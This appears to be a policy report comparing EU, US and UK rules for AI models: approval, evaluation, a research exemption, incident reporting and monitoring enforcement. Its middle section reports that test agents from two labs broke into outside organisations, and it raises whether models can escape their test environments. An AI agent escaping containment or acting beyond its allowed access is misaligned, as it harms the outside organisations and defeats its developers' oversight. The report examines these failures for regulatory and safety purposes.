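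Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned the sale of AI systems intended to make child abuse material or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban also covers a general image generator if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. Those safeguards must both prevent such output and correct misuse that people observe or report. A provider whose filter passed every test before release must still act when users find a way around it.

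### The Commission's powers over general-purpose models

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models. Providers of the most powerful ones must evaluate them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, a year before the European Commission could enforce them. Until then, the Commission planned to rely on warnings from a panel of independent scientists, according to *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap* (Bertuzzi, 2025). The Commission says the panel has 60 members, who also advise on methods of evaluation.

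Since 2 August 2026 the Commission, acting through its AI Office, has been able to demand information, evaluate a model itself and restrict its sale. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of yearly worldwide sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, stressed shortly before the powers began that companies must evaluate advanced models before placing them on the EU market (Virkkunen, in *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity*). But the provider does this evaluation and, unlike a medicine maker, can release its product without official approval. The EU aims to have stronger evaluation capacity of its own by 2027.

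The Omnibus also extended the AI Office's supervision from models to some complete systems. If a company builds a chatbot on its own general-purpose model, the AI Office supervises both. But if the airline builds an agent on a supplier's model, the AI Office supervises only the model, and a national authority supervises the agent. When a fault arises between the two, such as the double refund, each authority could find nothing wrong with the part it supervises.

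### Whether the research exemption covers a test that goes wrong

The EU AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development done before a model or system reaches the market. In the summer of 2026, agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing broke into outside organisations. The AI Office now has to decide whether the exemption protects the two companies.

Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. The office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The requests deal partly with whether developers run their models in environments the models can't escape. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the case raised doubts about whether the Act covers such escapes.

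On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). It had also asked whether the attacks reached any organisation based in the EU.

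The companies' best defence is the plain wording of the exemption, since the incidents happened during testing. Some lawyers say this puts the incidents outside the Commission's authority. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. There is some support for that view in the Act, under which providers of the most powerful models are expected to manage risks throughout a model's life. The exemption also does not cover testing "in real world conditions", but this may be of limited help to the Commission, because the Act uses the phrase for planned trials that gather data outside a laboratory, and nobody planned these break-ins. The exemption would be harder to claim if a model was already on sale when the test took place.

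A wide exemption would leave the period before release unregulated, though METR has warned that a model could already endanger outsiders then. A narrow one might discourage companies from testing for dangerous abilities or reporting tests that go wrong. The Commission could reduce that problem by penalising companies for weak containment but never for discovering a dangerous ability. US aviation has made a similar distinction since the 1970s. Pilots who promptly report their own unintentional violations to a NASA-run programme have usually escaped penalties, but the protection doesn't extend to accidents or crimes.

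### The United States and the United Kingdom

No US federal law requires developers to get approval before releasing an AI model, but some states require disclosure. Under California's SB 53, which covers the most powerful models and took effect in January 2026, large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and, with each new model, a summary of how they assessed those risks. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must alert an authority within 24 hours. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident.

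California's law goes further than Europe's in one respect, because large developers must also summarize for the state the risks from models they use internally. But it counts a loss of control over a model as an incident only if someone is killed or injured, so an agent that broke into a company and copied its files might not qualify. The law also covers only disasters, defined as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, so it doesn't apply to smaller errors such as wrong refunds.

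These state laws may not last. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

Government testing in the UK and the US depends largely on developers' cooperation. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation test models by agreement, often before release, but neither can stop a release because of its results. Developers have a reason to take part because they get free expert testing and some public trust, but a company that expects a bad result can decline. The White House's testing framework of August 2026 is also voluntary.

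A Senate bill that Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025 would come much closer to the approach for medicines. It would require developers of advanced AI to join a Department of Energy evaluation programme before releasing a model, with a fine of at least $1 million a day for releasing one without joining.

| Rules | Before release | After release | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
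| EU, high-risk systems | Testing and an assessment of compliance, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Monitoring and incident reports, formally since August 2026 | Mostly the provider, then national authorities |
| EU, most powerful general-purpose models | Evaluation by the provider | Continued risk management and incident reports | AI Office |
| California | Published plan and risk summary | Incident reports | State emergency office and attorney general |
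| US federal framework | Voluntary testing | No general duty | Federal agencies |
| UK | Voluntary testing | No general duty | AI Security Institute |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Compulsory federal evaluation | Depends on the programme | Department of Energy |

### Does approval slow useful products and favour large firms?

The delays that critics of the FDA complain about would be worse for software that changes every two weeks, since an approval that took three months would apply to a version six updates old. Europe's postponement also supports the critics, because a regulator can't check a product against an unfinished standard, and AI standards have taken longer to write than lawmakers assumed.

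Regulators can approve planned changes to a product along with the product itself. The FDA lets the maker of an AI medical device describe planned updates in its original application, including how it will test each one. An update that stays within the plan needs no new application. This works for foreseeable changes, such as retraining on new scans, but it would do little for an agent that gains the ability to make payments.

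Large firms also bear fixed costs more easily. A $2 million test programme would take 0.02% of a company's yearly revenue if that revenue is $10 billion, but 40% if it is a start-up's $5 million. The EU gives smaller companies simpler paperwork and lower maximum fines, although White & Case notes that many of the substantive requirements still apply. Lawmakers can't go much further without weakening protection, because a start-up's hiring tool can reject as many people as a large company's.

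Shared test methods would help more. Craig Deckard argues that small organisations can't develop their own and would benefit most from ready-made standard ones. Singapore has run a pilot that paired companies using AI with specialist testers to examine the finished applications. Approval can even help a small firm, because a hospital that would otherwise buy from a familiar supplier may trust an unknown one that has an independent certificate.

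TRENDS Research & Advisory regards the loss of public trust as a greater danger than slower innovation. It measures neither, and the balance surely differs between a tool that drafts letters and one that advises surgeons. The case for approval is strongest where the possible harms are severe and irreversible.

### Does anyone enforce monitoring?

A duty to monitor is easy to pass into law because it costs companies little at launch. It can weaken afterwards, as it has with medicines, and AI regulators start with few staff. Before the Commission's new powers began, only 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández. Companies have not made up for this shortage. A 2025 survey cited by TRENDS Research & Advisory found that fewer than half of organisations monitored their AI systems in use for accuracy, drift and misuse, and only 9% of small companies did.

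Incident reporting can also make the company that looks hardest for problems appear the most dangerous, as may happen with crash reports for automated vehicles. A company that records nothing can truthfully say it knows of no incidents. If the regulator fines only those who report late, the easiest way for a company to comply is to avoid learning about incidents.

Stronger powers can give companies more reason to hand over their logs. For the AI systems it supervises directly, the AI Office can inspect a company's premises, order it to preserve data and demand access to the system. It can also impose daily penalty payments of up to 5% of average daily turnover until the company complies. For a company with yearly sales of €36.5 billion, or €100 million a day, refusing an inspection could cost up to €5 million a day. The AI Office still has to know which company to inspect before it can use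 these powers.

Customers, employees and security researchers see failures that a company has missed or hidden, so their reports can help the regulator choose where to inspect. The regulator can also check whether the company's own monitoring found the same failures, and it can ask for more than a list of incidents. The airline could report how many cancellations its agent handled, how many its staff audited at random, and how many of its planted failures raised an alarm. A report of no wrong refunds in 25,000 audited cancellations would be useful if the monitor had also caught 90 of 100 planted failures. If a company reported no wrong refunds but had audited no cancellations, the regulator would have reason to send an inspector.
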